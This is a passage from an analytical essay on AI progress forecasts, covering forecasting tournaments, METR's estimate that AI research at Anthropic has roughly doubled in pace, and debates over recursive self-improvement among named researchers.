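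These lists are not a fair sample, though, because people remember predictions that failed spectacularly. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by recording everyone's answers in advance. In one, participants predicted the best scores on three benchmarks for June 2025. Experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that models reached, and forecasters with excellent records on other subjects underestimated progress even more (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In an earlier Open Philanthropy review of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing, the number of publications and perhaps the economic effects.

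Forecasters then seem to have adjusted. According to Epoch AI, their predictions of benchmark scores for 2025 were slightly too high, but they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI adds that someone can predict scores well and still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because they think the scores are a poor guide to it.

Detailed scenarios have had mixed results. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project compares progress in the 80% time horizon for coding with its own forecasts. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in its model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph it originally showed, which contained an error.

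On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with the middle of her range between 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from five for the previous leader. On March 5, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative" and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

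Her second guess may be worse than her first. METR's November figure of about a working week (40 hours) is at the top of her January range. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would take nearly five more months to reach 100 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime, and unreleased models may do better. Still, someone who had ignored the February result would have come reasonably close.

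In large surveys of AI researchers, the date by which human-level AI was given an even chance of arriving also moved earlier, from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. Newly discovered problems do not seem to be pushing the estimate back.

### AI that helps to solve the rest

All these records come from a time when people did nearly all the research. If AI now does a growing share of it, later problems could take less time even if they are harder. Suppose each problem is d times as hard as the last, and research speeds up by a factor of v from one problem to the next. The ratio in the series is then r = d/v:

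| Each problem is harder by a factor of | Research speeds up by a factor of | r | Total if the first takes 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 32 years |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | No end |

The best evidence on the speed of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks METR's staff had access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the calculation behind this, which found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

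METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have run at about 1.2 times the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

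The doubling is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could argue that ability jumped once and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't judge the strongest part of the case. The index also mostly covers tasks with clear answers, which have not been the main concern.

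Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubled progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' productivity. Progress comes from more computing and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles to four units while computing still contributes one, methods must contribute three. Improving methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. The easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

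This calculation is very sensitive to its starting figure. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, methods have to contribute 1.8 times as much as before, which takes only 3.2 times the labour. The calculation also assumes that labour and computing have equal weight. Employees' reports are weak support, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

By contrast, Google reported in October that its internal index of ability had kept rising at a steady rate and that it saw no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt. The company attributed the unusually good performance of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and a larger effort by its staff. Yet in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News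 International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The chief may have been promoting the company's models, or things may have changed within weeks. The two statements can also both be true if each improvement is harder to find than the last and AI helps just enough to keep progress steady. This case is the row in the table where d and v are equal.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the real position is worse than that. He estimates that the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that returns diminish sharply, that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that AI does much worse on real research than on benchmarks. He also said in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's report has since weakened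 that claim. His main argument survives, because research can speed up for a year while computing and staff are growing and still slow down when that growth stops. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* gives a more practical reason for doubt. Companies that add more agents and computing power to a problem also get more repetition and wasted work, so the article predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. This waste should be measurable. If ten times as many agents produce only twice as many useful results, Cotra's tenfold boost to labour will be hard to repeat.

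### Where researchers stand

Bengio has changed his mind more than most. In 2018 he had "no clue" when human-level AI would come. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and many other leading researchers had thought it was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could be a few years or decades away. His reason was the leap in ability of systems such as ChatGPT. He gave up the expectation that the hills out of sight would take a long time, but he did not claim to have seen the last one. His image of the hills had never supported that expectation.

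LeCun still believes that language models can't supply an understanding of the physical world. His failed example about the table shows how risky it is to name one fact that a model can't learn from text. The slow progress of household robots is better evidence for his view. But even he wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", which leaves little time to solve 50 more major problems.

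Chollet argued in 2025 that making models larger and training them on more text had stopped improving their ability to handle truly new problems. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he called for tests of how efficiently a system explores and learns. Models have since passed such a test, at least in the adapted setup. He can reply that companies achieved this by means other than training larger models on more text. That is largely true, since much of the improvement came from reasoning and practice on checkable tasks. In August 2025 he told Patel that he had cut his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. The foundation he helped to start says that mastering ARC-AGI-3 does not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

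In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AGI was at least a decade away and that companies were exaggerating what agents could do (Fortune, 2025). He called the agents' output "slop". Two months later he was calling them "alien tools", according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). His reason, according to The Decoder, was that coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. He had changed his mind about programming, which is compatible with still thinking AGI is ten years off.

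Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, rejected the claim that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. He had helped write the definition behind the ten-part ability profile, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* complains that he now relies on ten conditions from a bet, several of which describe something closer to superintelligence. If that is accurate, the remaining gap has grown because he raised the standard for AGI, not because hidden problems came to light.

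Others expect AI to take over AI research soon. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as giving a more than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no people involved by the end of 2028. Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's estimate and finds it consistent with METR's report. Anthropic calls the outcome possible but not inevitable in *When AI builds itself*. The company has a commercial interest in seeming close to it, but it also has data that nobody else can see.

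Wiblin went through the evidence of acceleration up to July and found it less decisive than it first looked. He thinks one of the biggest open questions is why models do so much better on clean tasks than on messy ones. The tests closest to answering this are odd experiments, such as a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. AI research includes both clean and messy tasks. Agents can already write and test code, but at OpenAI people still choose what to study, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. Todd's mid-2027 date for Claude leading research therefore requires models to get much better at choosing research directions within about seven months.
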